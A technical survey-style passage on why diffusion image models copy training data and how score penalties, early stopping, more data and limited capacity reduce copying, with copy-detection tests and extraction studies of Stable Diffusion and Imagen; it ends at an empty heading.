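# Regularisation against memorisation in diffusion models: score penalties, consistent estimators, early stopping and limited capacity

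## How diffusion models are trained and how copying is measured

A diffusion model generates new data, most often images, by starting from random noise and repeatedly applying a neural network that removes some of it. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion, Imagen and DALL·E 2 work this way. To build one, engineers add random noise to training examples and train the network to remove it.

A diffusion model is meant to draw new samples from the distribution its training examples came from. But the network is trained only on those examples, and the exact solution to its training problem makes the sampler reproduce them. Most diffusion models in use do produce new images, so something in their design or training must keep them from reaching that solution.

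### Noising and generation

Each training example is a vector of d numbers, for a picture its pixel values. The noising process buries this vector in Gaussian noise over a time t that runs from 0 to T. Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, write it as a stochastic differential equation, an equation of motion with a random term:

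dx = −½ β(t) x dt + √g(t) dW

Here W is Brownian motion, β(t) sets how fast the original signal shrinks, and g(t) sets how fast noise is added. The equation is linear in x, so a point that starts at x₀ has a Gaussian distribution at time t, with mean m(t)x₀ and noise variance σ²(t) in every coordinate.

Two versions are common. In the "variance exploding" process, β is zero, so the signal keeps its size (m = 1) while noise is added to it; with g(t) = 2t, the noise variance is t². In the "variance preserving" process, β equals g, so the signal fades as the noise grows. With both set to 1, m(t) is e^(−t/2), σ²(t) is 1 − e^(−t), and the end point is close to a standard Gaussian. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) uses this second process at twice the speed.

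Running the process backwards takes one more ingredient, the score. Let p(x, t) be the density of the noised data at time t. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p(x, t), an arrow at every point x that points towards regions where noised data are denser. Given the score s(x, t), a sampler can start from Gaussian noise at time T and follow an ordinary differential equation back to time 0:

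dx/dt = −½ β(t) x − ½ g(t) s(x, t)

It can also follow a stochastic version, which doubles the score term and injects fresh noise along the way:

dx = [−½ β(t) x − g(t) s(x, t)] dt + √g(t) dB

where B is Brownian motion in reversed time. With the exact score, both equations reproduce the distribution of the noised data at every t and so end at the data distribution. The paths differ. Under the ordinary equation a starting point fixes the final image, while under the stochastic one the same start can lead to many images.

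A working sampler differs slightly from this ideal. It starts from an exact Gaussian instead of the true noised distribution, takes finite steps, and usually stops at a small positive noise variance instead of zero. This last choice is called early stopping of sampling, which is different from ending training early. Baptista and colleagues treat all three as errors that a designer can make as small as needed. Only the error in approximating the score is uncontrolled, so work on regularisation focuses mostly on the score.

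### The training loss

Ideally, one would train the network to minimise the average squared difference between its output and the true score, meaning the score of the distribution that the training points came from, after noise is added. This loss can't be computed because the true distribution is unknown. Denoising score matching instead uses a target computed from a single training example x₀. The noised example is x = m(t)x₀ + σ(t)η, where η is a standard Gaussian vector. The network is trained to match the score of x given x₀, which is exactly −(x − m(t)x₀)/σ²(t), or equivalently −η/σ(t).

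The substitution works even though the target depends on which example was drawn, because the loss is a squared error. At any noisy point x, the prediction that minimises squared error is the average of all the targets that could have occurred there, weighted by how likely each was. This average is exactly the score of the whole noised distribution. The computable loss therefore differs from the ideal one only by a constant, and the same function minimises both.

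In practice the network usually predicts the noise itself. A training step picks an example xₙ, a random time t and a noise vector η, shows the network the mixture, and adjusts the parameters to reduce

| ε(m(t)xₙ + σ(t)η, t) − η |²

where ε is the network's output. The score is then −ε/σ(t). This form is easier to optimise, because the target stays the same size at every noise level. It has a cost, as Baptista and colleagues note: dividing by σ(t) forces the resulting score to blow up as the noise variance goes to zero, which is wrong for data that have an ordinary smooth density.

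This loss cannot reach zero, however large the network is. The noise is continuous, so the same noisy point can come from many combinations of example and noise, and no function of the noisy point can recover η every time. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, treat this as the difference from ordinary supervised learning, where a network can fit every training label perfectly and still do well on new cases. In a diffusion model, only one function attains the lowest possible training loss, and it is useless for generating anything new.

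### The empirical score

Everything said so far about the minimiser assumed an average over the full data distribution. Training averages over N examples instead, and the minimiser changes accordingly. It becomes the empirical score, the score of the training points with Gaussian noise added. Baptista and colleagues give it in closed form:

s_N(x, t) = −(1/σ²(t)) · (x − m(t) Σₙ wₙ(x, t) xₙ)

The weights wₙ are positive, add up to one, and are proportional to exp(−|x − m(t)xₙ|² / 2σ²(t)). The empirical score is therefore the vector from x to a weighted average of the scaled training points m(t)xₙ, divided by the noise variance σ²(t). The scaled points nearest x get the most weight. The true score has the same form, but it averages over every point the true distribution could have produced.

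The difference between the true and empirical scores depends on the noise level. Suppose the true distribution is a standard Gaussian on the line, the training set consists of two points at +1 and −1, and the noising process is variance exploding. The true score is −x/(1 + σ²). The weighted average of the two training points is tanh(x/σ²), so the empirical score is (tanh(x/σ²) − x)/σ². At x = 0.5 with σ² = 4, the true score is −0.10 and the empirical score is −0.094. With σ² = 0.01, the true score is about −0.5, which points towards the centre, while the empirical score is +50, which points towards the training point at +1. The two scores therefore agree early in generation and diverge near the end, when the weights concentrate on a single training point and dividing by σ² makes the pull towards it grow without bound as σ² shrinks. A sampler that follows the empirical score all the way ends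 on a training example, except from exceptional starting points.

Regularisation is anything that keeps the learned score away from this solution, whether by design or as a side effect of training. A standard example is ridge regression, which fits a line by least squares but adds a penalty for large squared coefficients. The penalty makes the fit to the training data slightly worse, but the coefficients vary less from one dataset to another.

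### What a good result would be

Statisticians often want an estimator to be asymptotically consistent, meaning that the estimate converges to the true quantity as N grows without limit. This is a reasonable requirement, but it doesn't rule out copying at any particular N. The list of training examples is a consistent estimate of the true distribution in the usual sense. For example, random draws from a list of a million photographs will follow the distribution of photographs quite well, even though every draw is a copy.

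Marion and Wu therefore split "generalisation" into novelty and fidelity. Novelty is the absence of copies among the generated samples, and fidelity is how closely the samples follow the true data distribution. A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, while one that reproduces its training set has high fidelity but no novelty. A useful model needs both, and a regulariser can easily improve one while making the other worse. The usual quality score for images, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), does not distinguish new images from copies, so experiments on memorisation need a separate test.

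### Three tests for copies

Such a test gives a memorised fraction, the share of generated samples that it counts as copies. Three tests recur in the experiments, and a memorised fraction is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

The distance test counts a sample as a copy if it lies within some distance δ of a training point. Baptista and colleagues draw 20 training points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, generate 1,000 samples and count those within δ = 0.01 of a training point. A perfect sampler would land that close by chance about once in 2,000 draws, so a high count clearly indicates copying. A low count is weaker evidence of novelty, because a sampler that shifted each training point by slightly more than 0.01 would produce no samples that count as copies.

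On images, a fixed δ also flags generations that aren't copies. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tried a strict pixel threshold on models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Nearly everything it flagged was blue sky or green landscape. One generated sky was at distance 0.06 from its nearest training image but about as close to many other skies, whereas a real copy was at 0.07 from its original and above 0.2 from almost everything else. Any threshold loose enough to catch the copy would also flag the sky. Pixel distance also misses copies that the model has mirrored or shifted, because the pixels no longer line up.

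The ratio test compares a sample's distances to its two nearest training images. Bonnaire and colleagues count the sample as a copy if the distance to the nearest is less than a third of the distance to the second nearest. A generated sky that is about equally close to many training skies has a ratio near one, so it isn't counted as a copy. But if the training set holds two near-identical versions of an image, the test misses even a perfect copy, because the copy is about equally close to both. Nasr and colleagues reduced the effect of a single duplicate by dividing the nearest distance by half the average distance to the 50 closest training images.

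The ratio test also makes sense only in high dimensions. If training points are spread evenly in d dimensions, a sample that is not a copy falls below the one-third ratio with probability (1/3)^d, which is one in nine for points in the plane and negligible for images.

The similarity test compares images using vectors from a network called SSCD rather than pixels. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduced SSCD for content moderation, to recognise edited re-uploads of a known picture. Training pulls together the vectors of altered versions of one picture (flipped, cropped, recoloured, blurred, compressed, overlaid with text or emoji) and pushes apart those of different pictures. Marion and Wu count a sample as a copy when the cosine similarity between its vector and that of some training image exceeds 0.6.

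That threshold does not carry over from one dataset to another. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) raised it to 0.85 for embryo images, which all look much alike, after checking what altered versions of real images scored. *MONET* (2026), a large open image dataset deduplicated with SSCD, reports false positives on pictures that share a template. *SolidMark* (2025) criticises single thresholds in general because they do not show how the similarities are distributed on either side.

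SSCD compares whole images, so it can miss partial copying. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) give the example of a generated picture with a car copied from one training image and a tree from another. The picture should count as close to both sources, but with an ordinary distance the two sources would then have to be close to each other, which they are not. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) describes the same problem for copied backgrounds, where the part of the picture that changed dominates the comparison.

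None of the three thresholds comes with an error rate. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, show that an older statistical test, which checks whether samples lie closer to the training set than fresh data do, can report copying where there is none. They built a sampler that never saw the training set and drew from a narrower Gaussian than the data. The test indicated strong copying because samples from the dense centre of the data are close to most other points. Their remedy is to pool the training images with held-out images, shuffle the labels many times, and check whether the samples match the real training images more closely than they match a random half of the pool. The result still depends on the choice of statistic. Among 24 generators that reproduced essentially nothing, counting which set held each sample's nearest image wrongly flagged seven, while counting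 near-duplicates flagged none.

Majhi and Bagchi trained small diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps. They counted a sample as a copy if its distance from a training image was within a quarter of the typical distance between real images.

| Training images | Copies among 500 samples | Distinct images copied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 |
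| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000, trained for 300,000 steps | 24 | 21 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

Copying decreases as the training set grows, but returns with longer training. The zero in the last row may understate copying, because the comparison covered only 2,000 of the 50,000 training images.

### Copying in deployed image models

The first solid evidence on large models came from two studies of Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open text-to-image model trained on captioned pictures from the web. Somepalli and colleagues prompted it with 9,000 captions sampled from its training data and searched 12 million training images for matches. About 1.88 per cent of the outputs had a similarity above 0.5 to at least one of those images, and many of these outputs reused an object or a background and changed the rest. The same sofa appeared in roughly a fifth of the pictures whose prompt contained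 the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print". The 1.88 per cent figure probably understates how often the model copies objects and backgrounds, because the search covered less than 0.6 per cent of the training data.

Nasr and colleagues used a much stricter criterion for copying and searched for the worst cases. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images, generated 500 pictures for each, and looked for prompts that repeatedly produced nearly the same picture. From 175 million generations they recovered 94 training images by pixel distance, and 109 when they also judged by eye. They extracted 23 images from Imagen, a Google model with more parameters and a smaller training set, using only 1,000 prompts. Imagen also reproduced three of 500 unusual images that occurred just once in its training data, so a model can copy an image that isn't duplicated. On CIFAR-10, they recovered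 1,280 distinct training images from about a million samples generated by 16 models.

The gap between 1.88 per cent and about a hundred images in 175 million comes mostly from different definitions of a copy, and recent work by Majhi and Bagchi supports this. They tested Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 1,826 prompts already known to trigger copies of 61 images. They measured how similar each image was to its own generations and compared the result with that for ordinary training images treated the same way. At a 5 per cent false-discovery rate, 36 of the 61 images qualified as typically reproduced, and about 46 qualified when the test looked for occasional copies instead. Most of the copying was of layout, and only 2.1 per cent of the generations were pixel-level copies, which reproduced just five of the images. The simple rule of counting similarity above 0.5 as a copy worked well, with one false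 alarm in 2,365 control images. Because the prompts were chosen for triggering copies, none of these figures is a rate for everyday use.

*You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) notes that exact copying is much rarer in models trained on deduplicated data, and for Stable Diffusion 2.0 it studies only template copying, where a layout recurs with varying details. Template copying is easy to overlook because researchers commonly compare each output only with the training image whose caption served as the prompt, as *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) does for 446 such pairs on Stable Diffusion v1.4. When Majhi and Bagchi audited Stable Diffusion 2 in that way, no image qualified as reproduced, although 1,184 of the 1,576 generations copied some other image on the candidate list.

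Copying can also persist after further training. In the same audit, RealisticVision, a community model descended from Stable Diffusion v1.5, reproduced 30 of the 61 known images, including 29 of the 36 that v1.4 had reproduced. All of these tests require the training images, which outsiders do not have for most commercial generators, so the public evidence comes largely from open models that are now several years old.

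## Why the exact solution of the training problem returns the training set

Baptista and colleagues follow a single sample through the reverse process to explain why the empirical score leads to copies of training points. Their proof covers the ordinary differential equation for both the variance exploding and variance preserving processes, and they extend the argument to conditional models. The variance exploding case is simpler and contains the whole mechanism.

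### Weight collapse

With the empirical score inserted, the reverse equation for the variance exploding process becomes

dx/dt = (g(t) / 2σ²(t)) · (x − x̄(x, t))

where x̄(x, t) = Σₙ wₙ(x, t) xₙ is the weighted average of the training points that appears in the empirical score. Run backwards in time, this equation moves the sample towards x̄. The factor in front grows without bound as the noise variance goes to zero. When g(t) = 2t, for example, it is 1/t.

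A change of time variable removes that factor. Baptista and colleagues set

s = −ln σ(t)

so that s rises as the noise falls, and goes to infinity as σ goes to zero. Writing y(s) for the sample and ȳ for the weighted average in the new variable, they get

dy/ds = −(y − ȳ(y, s))

The sample now moves towards the weighted average ȳ at a speed equal to its distance from ȳ. The speed no longer depends on the noise schedule, and the noise reaches zero only as s goes to infinity. If ȳ were constant, the sample would approach it exponentially. At first, however, ȳ changes because the weights change as the sample moves and the noise falls.

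Near the end of sampling, one training point has nearly all the weight. Suppose the squared distance from the sample to its nearest training point is smaller, by at least δ², than the squared distance to any other. Then every other training point has a weight below exp(−δ²/2σ²). For δ² = 0.01, this bound is 0.61 at σ = 0.1, about 0.004 at σ = 0.03, and 2 × 10⁻²² at σ = 0.01. So a slightly larger weight on one training point can grow to nearly all the weight within a small range of noise levels. *The Statistical Thermodynamics of Generative Diffusion Models* treats this as a form of condensation, the physics term for a probability distribution contracting from a huge number of states onto a few.

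Once the weights have collapsed onto training point xₙ, the average ȳ nearly equals xₙ and the equation becomes dy/ds ≈ −(y − xₙ). The distance between the sample and xₙ therefore shrinks in proportion to e^(−s), which equals σ(t).

It remains to show that the sample can't drift towards a different training point after the weights have collapsed. Baptista and colleagues do this by dividing space into Voronoi cells, one for each training point, where a cell contains everything closer to its own training point than to any other. They shrink each cell slightly and show that, at low enough noise, the motion everywhere on the shrunken cell's boundary points inwards, so a sample inside at that stage can't leave.

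### What the theorem establishes

The theorem assumes N distinct training points. From any starting point, the reverse equation has exactly one solution down to zero noise, and the sample eventually stays within a bounded region. The sample therefore has at least one limit point, a place it comes arbitrarily close to again and again as the noise vanishes. Each limit point lies either inside a Voronoi cell or on a boundary between cells. A limit point inside a cell is that cell's training point, and the whole trajectory converges to it, with the distance between them at most a constant times σ(t).

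The theorem doesn't determine how often a sample ends on a boundary. Baptista and colleagues conjecture that this has probability zero when the starting point comes from a Gaussian, and their simulations are consistent with this. They ran the reverse equation with g(t) = 10^t on their 20 training points in the plane, starting from t = 1, where σ is about 2. The four plotted trajectories first drift towards the bulk of the data and can then change direction as a single training point begins to dominate. All four end on a training point. In 30 further runs, the distance to the end point shrank at the predicted rate regardless of the starting point.

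In the concurrent paper *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics via Data Geometry and Denoisers*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove the result needed for the conjecture. They study flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion and also generates samples by solving an ordinary differential equation. They show that almost every starting point leads to a definite end point, and that the end points follow the training distribution. When that distribution is a finite list of examples, the end points are training examples with probability one. Written in terms of σ, their equation is the same as the one above. The starting distributions differ slightly, but both have positive density everywhere, so a set of starting points with probability zero under one has probability zero under the other.

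The result of Wan and colleagues also shows that an exact solver returns each training example in proportion to how often it occurs in the training set, so a picture included ten times comes out ten times as often as a picture included once. The stochastic sampler does the same, because it passes through the same distributions.

### Two training points

The exceptional case is easiest to see with two training points, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the plane, and g(t) = 2t, so that σ = t. The boundary between their cells is the vertical axis. A sample that starts on this axis is equally far from both points, so both weights are one half and the weighted average is the origin. The equation reduces to dx/dt = x/t, with solution x(t) = x(T)·t/T. The sample therefore moves straight along the axis and ends at the midpoint of the two training points. If the training points were photographs, the result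 would be an equal blend of the two, which is neither a copy nor a good sample.

A start slightly off the axis behaves differently. Let u be the sample's horizontal distance from the axis. The weighted average has horizontal coordinate tanh(u/σ²), so

du/ds = −u + tanh(u/σ²)

For small u the right-hand side is close to u(1/σ² − 1). The offset therefore shrinks while σ is above 1 and grows once σ falls below 1, following u ∝ σ·e^(1/(2σ²)). A sample that starts at σ = 10 with an offset of 0.001 has an offset of 0.0002 at σ = 1, 0.008 at σ = 0.3 and 0.07 at σ = 0.25. Soon afterwards it moves towards (1, 0). Only a sample that starts exactly on the axis stays there, and a random start has zero probability of landing on the axis because a line has no area.

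Numerical rounding can create further exceptions. With four training points, Baptista and colleagues also saw samples stop halfway between two neighbours, because the weights of the other two points had been rounded to zero.

### When a sample becomes committed

With only two training points, choosing a side and choosing a training point are the same event. Real datasets have many examples of each class. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) uses methods from statistical physics to find that the two events then happen at different times, in the limit where both N and the dimension d are large.

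At the start of generation the sample is almost pure noise. The first transition, called speciation, comes when the noise has fallen to about the size of the largest direction of variation in the data. After it, the sample's broad class no longer changes. In an ImageNet experiment, for instance, the class is either panda or seashore. For a while the empirical and true scores still nearly agree, so the sample develops as a new member of its class. After the second transition, called collapse, a single training point dominates the weights in the empirical score, and the sample moves toward that point.

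Biroli and colleagues measured the collapse time in networks trained on 2,000 ImageNet images at two resolutions and on 200 images from LSUN, a set of larger photographs. They ran the stochastic sampler part of the way, duplicated the unfinished sample, and completed the two copies with independent noise. The copies ended on different training images when the sample was duplicated early, and on the same one when it was duplicated late. They also recorded when the training image nearest to the sample last changed. On all three datasets, the average time of this last change was close to the duplication time at which about 60 per cent of pairs ended on the same image, and it matched the theory's prediction well. They had to keep the training sets this small because their network could not represent the empirical score of a larger one at low noise.

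Wan and colleagues calculate a noise level below which a sample cannot leave a (slightly shrunken) cell. On CIFAR-10 this level averages σ ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to the last quarter of the steps in a widely used sampler. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a typical sample can settle in its cell earlier. The level is higher for isolated images and for duplicated ones, and Wan and colleagues suggest this explains why models copy duplicates more. But in their formula, a hundred copies of an image would raise the level only from 0.17 to about 0.20, so the hundredfold increase in how often an exact solver returns that image seems more important.

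### How much data it would take

More training data delays the collapse, and Biroli and colleagues explain how much is needed by comparing volumes. In high dimension, adding noise to a training point spreads it over a ball of radius about σ√d. At low noise the N balls are separate, and a sample inside one clearly came from the training point at its centre. At higher noise the balls grow until they fill the region that the true noised distribution occupies, and the individual training points no longer matter. Collapse happens at the noise level where the total volume of the balls equals the volume of that region.

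For data in Gaussian clusters with variance v in every coordinate, the balls have a total volume proportional to Nσ^d, and the true noised distribution occupies a volume proportional to (v + σ²)^(d/2). Setting these equal gives the noise variance at collapse:

σ²_C = v / (N^(2/d) − 1)

Because of the exponent 2/d, adding data lowers σ²_C very little when d is large. For 20 points in the plane with v = 1, the formula gives σ²_C ≈ 0.05, although it is only a rough guide in so few dimensions. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, the size of CIFAR-10, it gives about 140v, so a sample would commit to a training point while it was still almost entirely noise. Lowering σ²_C to v would take roughly 10⁴⁶² training examples. N must grow exponentially with d to keep the collapse at a fixed noise level.

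Photographs, however, are far from Gaussian clusters. Their pixels depend on one another, and researchers often model photographs as lying near a curved surface, or manifold, of much smaller dimension D. Achilli, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2025) repeat the calculation for such data in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Diffusion under the Manifold Hypothesis*. In the simplest case, a flat surface with equal variance in every direction, the formula is the same except that D replaces d and the variance along the surface replaces v. The requirement is then exponential in D, and *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) finds the same scaling.

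This is a large improvement, but it does not solve the problem. With D = 20 and 50,000 examples, collapse occurs when the noise variance is about half the variance along the surface. Lowering that fraction to a hundredth would take about 10²⁰ examples. Because σ²_C is positive for every finite N, more data only makes copying start later in the run.

Achilli and colleagues also looked for the noise level at which the noised training set is closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. This level is always below the collapse level, so every sample there belongs to one training point. Stopping at this level therefore gives the best fidelity by this measure, but poor novelty.

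Bonnaire and colleagues point out that real models stop copying with far less data than these formulas suggest, long before N becomes exponential in the dimension. Regularisation must therefore explain the difference.

### What a regulariser can change

Regularisation can change the equation dy/ds = −(y − ȳ) in a few ways. One is by limiting the size of the score near zero noise. The sample reaches a training point only because the score grows like 1/σ², which makes the range of s infinite. A penalty that keeps the score bounded makes this range finite, so the sample stops before it reaches the training point.

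Ending the run at a small positive σ also makes it finite, but gains much less. An exact solver then outputs a training example plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. For an image, this is a slightly grainy copy, even if a strict distance test no longer counts it as one.

A regulariser can instead keep the weights from concentrating on one training point. The sample then moves towards a weighted average of several nearby examples. The quality of that average depends on the shape of the data, since the average of two points on a curved surface generally lies off the surface.

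The remaining option is to restrict the functions the network can learn, through its size or the way it is trained. Wan and colleagues show that a network trained to predict the clean example from the noisy one still copies training examples if its prediction approaches the exact solution everywhere as σ goes to zero. An error in that prediction corresponds to an error 1/σ² times as large in the score, so a network whose score differed from the empirical score by a fixed amount at every noise level would still copy. To avoid copying, the difference has to grow about as fast as 1/σ² in at least some places.

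A regulariser's effect also depends on the noise level at which it acts. Biroli and colleagues warn that distorting the score before speciation could produce realistic images in the wrong proportions, such as too many pandas and too few seashores, whereas after collapse the exact score leads only to copies.

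## Tikhonov penalties on the score

The most direct way to keep the score from growing near the end of generation is to penalise large scores during training. Baptista and colleagues do this with a Tikhonov penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to the squared size of the score. The idea is the same as in ridge regression, but the penalty applies to the network's output. Weight decay applies a ridge penalty to the network's parameters, so it changes the score only indirectly.

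### The penalised solution

Fix a noise level t and a noisy point x. Let a be the empirical score there, and b the score that the network outputs. With the penalty, the loss at this point is

|b − a|² + bᵀΓb

The positive definite matrix Γ(t) sets the strength of the penalty and can change with the noise level. Multiplying out gives bᵀ(I + Γ)b − 2b·a + |a|², where I is the identity matrix. Completing the square turns this into

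(b − (I + Γ)⁻¹a)ᵀ (I + Γ) (b − (I + Γ)⁻¹a) + terms without b

The quadratic term is never negative, and it equals zero only when b = (I + Γ)⁻¹a. The minimiser is therefore the empirical score multiplied by (I + Γ)⁻¹. The same penalty works with denoising score matching because it depends only on the network's output, so taking the target from a single training example still changes the loss only by a constant.

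If Γ = γI with γ fixed, the penalty divides the score by 1 + γ at every noise level. In the time variable s = −ln σ, the reverse equation becomes dy/ds = −(y − ȳ)/(1 + γ). The sample moves more slowly but still reaches a training point, because s runs to infinity. With γ = 1, its distance to that point shrinks like √σ instead of σ. A fixed penalty also distorts the score at high noise, where the empirical score is nearly correct.

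The penalty therefore has to grow as the noise falls. Baptista and colleagues choose Γ = (c/σ²(t)) I, where c is a small positive constant. This multiplies the empirical score by σ²/(σ² + c), which leaves

−(x − m(t) Σₙ wₙ(x, t) xₙ) / (σ²(t) + c)

The penalty changes the score's denominator from σ²(t) to σ²(t) + c, which never reaches zero. As Baptista (2026) points out in *Dynamics and Memorization Behaviour of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, the score near a training point xₙ is about −(x − xₙ)/c at the end of generation. If Γ grew like a smaller power of 1/σ², the score would still be unbounded. The penalty halves the score at σ² = c but reduces it by only 1 per cent at σ² = 99c, so it barely affects early generation. It is also simple to implement because the training loss weights each noise level by σ²(t), which makes the penalty c times the squared score, with the same c at every noise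 level.

### A shorter run

With the penalised score, the reverse equation for the variance exploding process is

dx/dt = (g(t) / 2(σ²(t) + c)) · (x − x̄(x, t))

Setting s = −½ ln(σ²(t) + c) turns this into dy/ds = −(y − ȳ), the same equation as without the penalty, except that s now stops at −½ ln c when the noise reaches zero (about 2.3 for c = 0.01). Once one training point has nearly all the weight, the sample approaches it at the usual rate, but the run ends before the sample reaches it. This argument is an approximation. Baptista and colleagues don't prove a counterpart to their theorem for the penalised equation, and in March 2026 Baptista still listed that equation's dynamics as future work.

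Stopping the sampler early has almost the same effect as the penalty. A sampler that follows the unpenalised empirical score and stops at σ² = c also ends at s = −½ ln c, so the sample contracts towards its training point by nearly the same factor. The penalised weights are sharper, however, because at a given s they use noise variance e^(−2s) − c, while the unpenalised weights use e^(−2s).

For example, with training points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a sample at (0.1, 0), c = 0.1 and e^(−2s) = 0.15, the nearer point has 79 per cent of the weight without the penalty and 98 per cent with it. By the end of the penalised run it has all the weight. So the penalty shortens the run but doesn't make the sample an average of several training points. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach and flattens the weights.

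Li, Chen and Li (2024), in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, prove that an early-stopped sampler using the empirical score produces output close to a kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian on every training point. On CIFAR-10, its samples are blurred copies of training images, like those made by adding noise to the images directly. Li, Chen and Li also prove that the average error of the empirical score becomes small with enough data, so a small average error does not prevent copying.

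The penalty does not remove any information about the training set from the exact solution. Anyone who knows c can multiply the penalised score by (σ² + c)/σ² to recover the empirical score, then run the sampler until it reaches the training examples. With a trained network, this multiplication would also magnify the network's errors, so the recovery would be less exact.

### One training point in the plane

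A single training point at the origin of the plane shows what kind of samples the penalty produces. That point always has all the weight, so the reverse equation has an exact solution:

x(0) = x(T) · √(c / (σ²(T) + c))

If the starting point is Gaussian with variance σ²(T) in each coordinate, the output is Gaussian around the training point with variance cσ²(T)/(σ²(T) + c), which is slightly less than c. In effect, the sampler only adds noise to the training point.

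In two dimensions, the share of such samples within a distance δ of the training point is about 1 − exp(−δ²/2c).

| c | Standard deviation of the blur | Share within 0.01 | Share within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.003 | 99% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 39% | 100% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.03 | 5% | 99% |
| 10⁻² | 0.1 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 10⁻¹ | 0.3 | 0.05% | 5% |

Baptista and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each value of c, using 20 training points in the plane, and measured the share of samples within 0.01 of a training point. All the samples counted as copies at c = 10⁻⁵, and most were far from the training data at c = 10⁻² and above. The share predicted by the one-point formula falls from 99 per cent at c = 10⁻⁵ to 0.5 per cent at c = 10⁻².

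With 20 points in the plane, a sample settles on one training point at a noise variance of roughly 0.05. If c is 0.01 or less, the penalty has little effect until after that, and from then on the sample behaves as it does in the one-point example, which explains the agreement.

Blurring alone can therefore account for the measured fall in copying. A program that picked one of the 20 points at random and added noise with standard deviation 0.1 would have a memorised fraction of only about half a per cent. Even at c = 10⁻⁴, where all the samples plotted by Baptista and colleagues appear to sit on training points, only 39 per cent are within 0.01 of one according to the formula. Baptista and colleagues warn that preventing collapse onto the training set doesn't necessarily produce novel content.

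In the plane, blurring is a reasonable way to estimate a smooth density. A common rule of thumb for kernel density estimates would put Gaussians of variance 0.37 around these 20 points, more than any c in the table. But a grainy version of a training image is still a copy, even though its distance from the original, about √(dc), can easily exceed a fixed δ when d is in the thousands. The ratio test is harder to pass, because it flags the copy until √(dc) exceeds about 0.35L, where L is the distance from the copied image to the nearest other training image.

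### The bias that remains with unlimited data

For a fixed c, the penalty distorts the samples however much data there is. Suppose the data are standard Gaussian and the training set is unlimited, so that the empirical score equals the true score, −x/(1 + σ²) in each coordinate. Write v for σ²(t) and V for its value at the start of the run. With the penalised score, the reverse equation becomes

dx/dv = ½ · vx / ((v + c)(1 + v))

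Now start the sampler from the exact noised distribution, which has variance 1 + V, and integrate from v = V down to v = 0. The samples end with standard deviation

[(V + c) / (c(1 + V))]^(c / (2(1 − c)))

The correct value is 1. Baptista and colleagues use a process with V ≈ 3.9. With c = 0.1, this gives 1.12, a spread 12 per cent too wide. The excess approaches 14 per cent as V grows. With c = 0.01 it is about 2 per cent.

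This bias would be hard to see in their experiments because they start the sampler with variance V instead of 1 + V. This makes the starting distribution 11 per cent too narrow, which almost exactly cancels the excess at c = 0.1.

The size of the bias depends on how c compares with the variance of the data in each direction. In directions where the data's variance is much smaller than c, the output's variance is about c. If photographs lie on a low-dimensional surface, this applies to every direction off the surface, and the penalty leaves noise there with a standard deviation of about √c, even with unlimited training photographs.

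Asymptotic consistency therefore requires c to shrink as the training set grows, but the derivation of the penalty gives no rule for how fast. There is such a rule for the density floor, which sets a minimum for the density in the denominator of the score.

### Penalised networks

A trained network only approximates the exact minimiser, so Baptista and colleagues also tested the penalty on small networks with two hidden layers. They again used 20 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, but with the variance preserving process. They set c to 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and raised the threshold for a copy from 0.01 to 0.1 to allow for errors in the learned score. The training points were on average 0.43 from their nearest neighbour, and the closest pair was 0.08 apart.

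As c increased, the samples spread away from the training points and the memorised fraction fell. Baptista and colleagues also tracked the learned score at a fixed location away from the data. At smaller c, this score more closely followed the growth of the empirical score near zero noise.

Blurring would again produce such a fall. The last column of the table gives 99, 39 and 5 per cent for these three values of c, although the formula is only approximate for this process. A perfect sampler would also land within 0.1 of one of the 20 points in about 5 per cent of draws, so at c = 0.1 the test could not distinguish blurred copies from new samples.

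Baptista and colleagues see a practical advantage in the penalty, because it can be difficult to know when to stop training or how small to make the network. The penalty replaces those choices with a single number, c. But their experiment measured only the distance to the training points, so it doesn't show which value of c gives the best fidelity.

### Score loss and noise-prediction loss

The choice of what the network outputs can have an effect similar to that of a penalty. Baptista and colleagues compared networks that output the score directly with networks that predict the noise, using the same architecture and weighting of noise levels for both.

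The exact solution for the score is the same whether a network outputs the score directly or predicts the noise, but predicting the noise makes it easier to represent. A network that outputs the score has to learn to produce very large values near zero noise, whereas dividing the predicted noise by σ(t) produces them automatically.

The noise-predicting networks copied more than the score networks at every width after 200,000 passes through the training set, and at every training length with the width fixed at 256. Baptista and colleagues therefore suggest using the score loss for data with an ordinary smooth density. However, the score loss is often harder to optimise, so part of the gap may have arisen because the score networks were further from their exact solution.

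This advice probably doesn't carry over to photographs. If the data lie near a surface of low dimension, the true score also grows without bound as the noise falls, because it has to bring noisy points back to the surface. A network that cannot produce large scores would leave its samples off the surface.

### Tests on images

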